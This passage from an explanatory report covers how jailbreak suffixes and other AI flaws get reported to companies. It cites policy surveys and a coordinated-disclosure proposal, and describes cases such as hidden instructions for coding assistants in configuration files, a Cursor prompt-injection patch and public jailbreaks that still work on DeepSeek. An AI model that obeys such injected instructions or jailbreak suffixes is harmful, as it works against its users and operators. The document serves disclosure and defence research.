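Someone who finds a working suffix may have nowhere to report it. Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies from lists by the market research firm Gartner, all of which make products with substantial AI capabilities. They searched each company's website, bug bounty platforms and the wider web for a reporting policy. They classified the policies' contents and used archived copies to trace changes since 2018.

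The researchers found no public reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. About 40% offered payment for valid reports, and 16% accepted reports under a formal policy without paying. The remaining 8% gave only a contact address or something similar. The researchers may have missed some channels, but an outsider trying to report a suffix would probably have missed them too.

Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI problems in their policies. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and eight of those excluded them. The study's finding that companies commonly reject jailbreak reports is therefore based on few policies. Most of the other policies don't address jailbreaks, so someone who finds one can't know in advance how the company will respond.

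Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI problems. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". OpenAI argued that model safety problems aren't separate flaws that it can fix directly. Meta cited problems that researchers can't reproduce consistently. Meta's reason is weaker for a stored suffix, because anyone can rerun it on downloaded weights.

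Some companies accept reports that their bounties exclude. Google runs a separate programme for abuse risks, and Piao and colleagues describe eight companies, including OpenAI, that offer another channel, such as a form or an email address, usually without payment. Anthropic has expanded its bounty programme to improve its safeguards. Bounties that cover jailbreaks may pay little. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's guardrail and $15,000 for extracting its weights, which are already public for an open-weight model.

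How a finder describes a suffix could also affect how a company responds. Of the five companies whose policies mentioned adversarial examples, four accepted them and one didn't. A GCG suffix is both an adversarial example and a jailbreak, and AVID files garak's suffix test under adversarial examples. Companies were most willing to accept reports about broken security goals, such as access to another customer's data. They would therefore probably be more likely to accept a report that a suffix made an AI agent leak private files than a report that it made a chatbot give a forbidden answer.

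Problems with content, such as discrimination and misinformation, made up 41% of the publicly recorded incidents in the study, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about them. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least monitor these problems and provide a separate way to report them, though they don't argue that every such problem belongs in a bounty programme.

The study covers policies up to August 2025. Piao and colleagues' 2026 poster has the same main figures, so the poster doesn't show whether companies have improved since then.

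### What a useful report would contain

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) argues that AI needs its own process for reporting flaws. In ordinary software, whoever finds a flaw can usually show that an attack works, and the vendor can fix the code. A flaw in a model may be probabilistic, and fixing it may require retraining the model, changing its design or narrowing its purpose.

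Their example of a weak report is one email that a spam filter failed to catch. People expect filters to make mistakes, and the supplier can add the email to its training data. A report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is much more valuable. By this standard, a single forbidden answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of a flaw, while a universal suffix with a measured success rate is strong evidence.

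Cattell and Ghosh propose that an adjudicator decide which reports are valid. Developers would define what a model is supposed to do in its model card, a document that describes the model and its uses. As with the CVE rules, a developer's promises would then affect whether a suffix counts as a flaw. A possible drawback is that developers could promise less so that fewer reports are judged valid.

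They also question how urgent adversarial examples are, because many such attacks are fragile and take expertise, and real attackers usually have easier options. This argument is mainly about attacks on images. It applies only partly to suffixes, since reusing a universal suffix takes no expertise.

### Reports that led to a fix

Some reports lead to repairs. Proofpoint, an email security company, had a machine learning system that returned its exact scores, which made the model much easier for outsiders to copy. The problem received a CVE identifier, and Cattell and Ghosh report that Proofpoint responded by limiting the information its service returned, which left the model itself unchanged.

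A company may also fix an AI flaw that its policy doesn't mention. Piao and colleagues found nothing about AI problems in the policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. Cursor had nevertheless patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code through its agent.

In March 2025, researchers at Pillar Security showed that attackers could hide instructions for coding assistants in shared configuration files. According to PromptRiskDB, GitHub responded by adding a warning for files that contain hidden text, while Cursor decided that the risk was the users' responsibility. GitHub's warning was a partial repair, since it made the attack easier to notice but did not make the model better at resisting it.

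The closest example of a jailbreak report leading to a repair is the filter Anthropic trained after Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5. Mozilla also implies that reports to 0DIN led to fixes, saying its six newly named techniques worked "before we closed the loop", but it doesn't explain which developers changed what. AVID's record of one of the six, Incremental Table Completion, includes DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3. Both have downloadable weights, so a fix to a hosted service would leave private copies unchanged.

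Piao and colleagues recount that Boucher and others told several companies about an attack that used invisible changes to text to mislead commercial language systems. Boucher's group received little response, and most companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

All the documented repairs changed a hosted service or the software around a model. There appears to be no documented case of a developer correcting the weights of an open-weight model because of a report about an adversarial suffix.

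### Why open weights resist repair

A company that hosts its own model can add a filter or replace the weights, and every customer gets the change at once. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish corrected weights, but this doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. Each host has to decide whether to switch, and may have to repeat its own testing and fine-tuning first.

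MITRE notes that developers update their guardrails as new jailbreaks appear. For an open-weight model, an update protects only the services whose operators install it. Until then, operators can still block the suffix given in a report.

Reporting is also harder when several models are built from the same weights. One company may fine-tune a public model, and another may build a product on the result. All three versions can share a flaw, although the product's maker controls neither of the underlying models. Piao and colleagues point out that researchers may not know where to send a report, especially if a company doesn't disclose which model it uses. They want such companies to forward reports to the model's developer, or name the developer so the finder can report the problem directly.

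If the original developer corrects the weights, the company that fine-tuned the old ones would need to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected ones, and the product's maker would need to adopt the resulting model. Neither has to do this, and the original developer may not know that they exist. A fine-tuned model also may not inherit the vulnerability, since fine-tuning stopped many suffixes from working in the *Snare* experiments.

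A developer's best chance to make a lasting repair is in its next model, when it can add reported attacks to the training data and test the new weights before release. Developers don't always do this, as DeepSeek's recent history shows. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025). This gave the company clear public evidence that its guardrails were weak.

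More than a year later, Struppek and colleagues tried a public jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Someone had made it for DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared it on social media, but it worked unchanged. They conclude that any updates to the model's safeguards had failed to address a publicly known attack. The 2025 tests used other prompts, so together the results show a continuing weakness rather than a single flaw that persisted the whole time.

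Open weights don't fully explain this failure, because Struppek and colleagues ran their tests through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have blocked the jailbreak with a filter. It is unclear whether anyone had reported the jailbreak to DeepSeek or only posted it publicly. The jailbreak was readable text, so the case doesn't show how DeepSeek would respond to a reported suffix.
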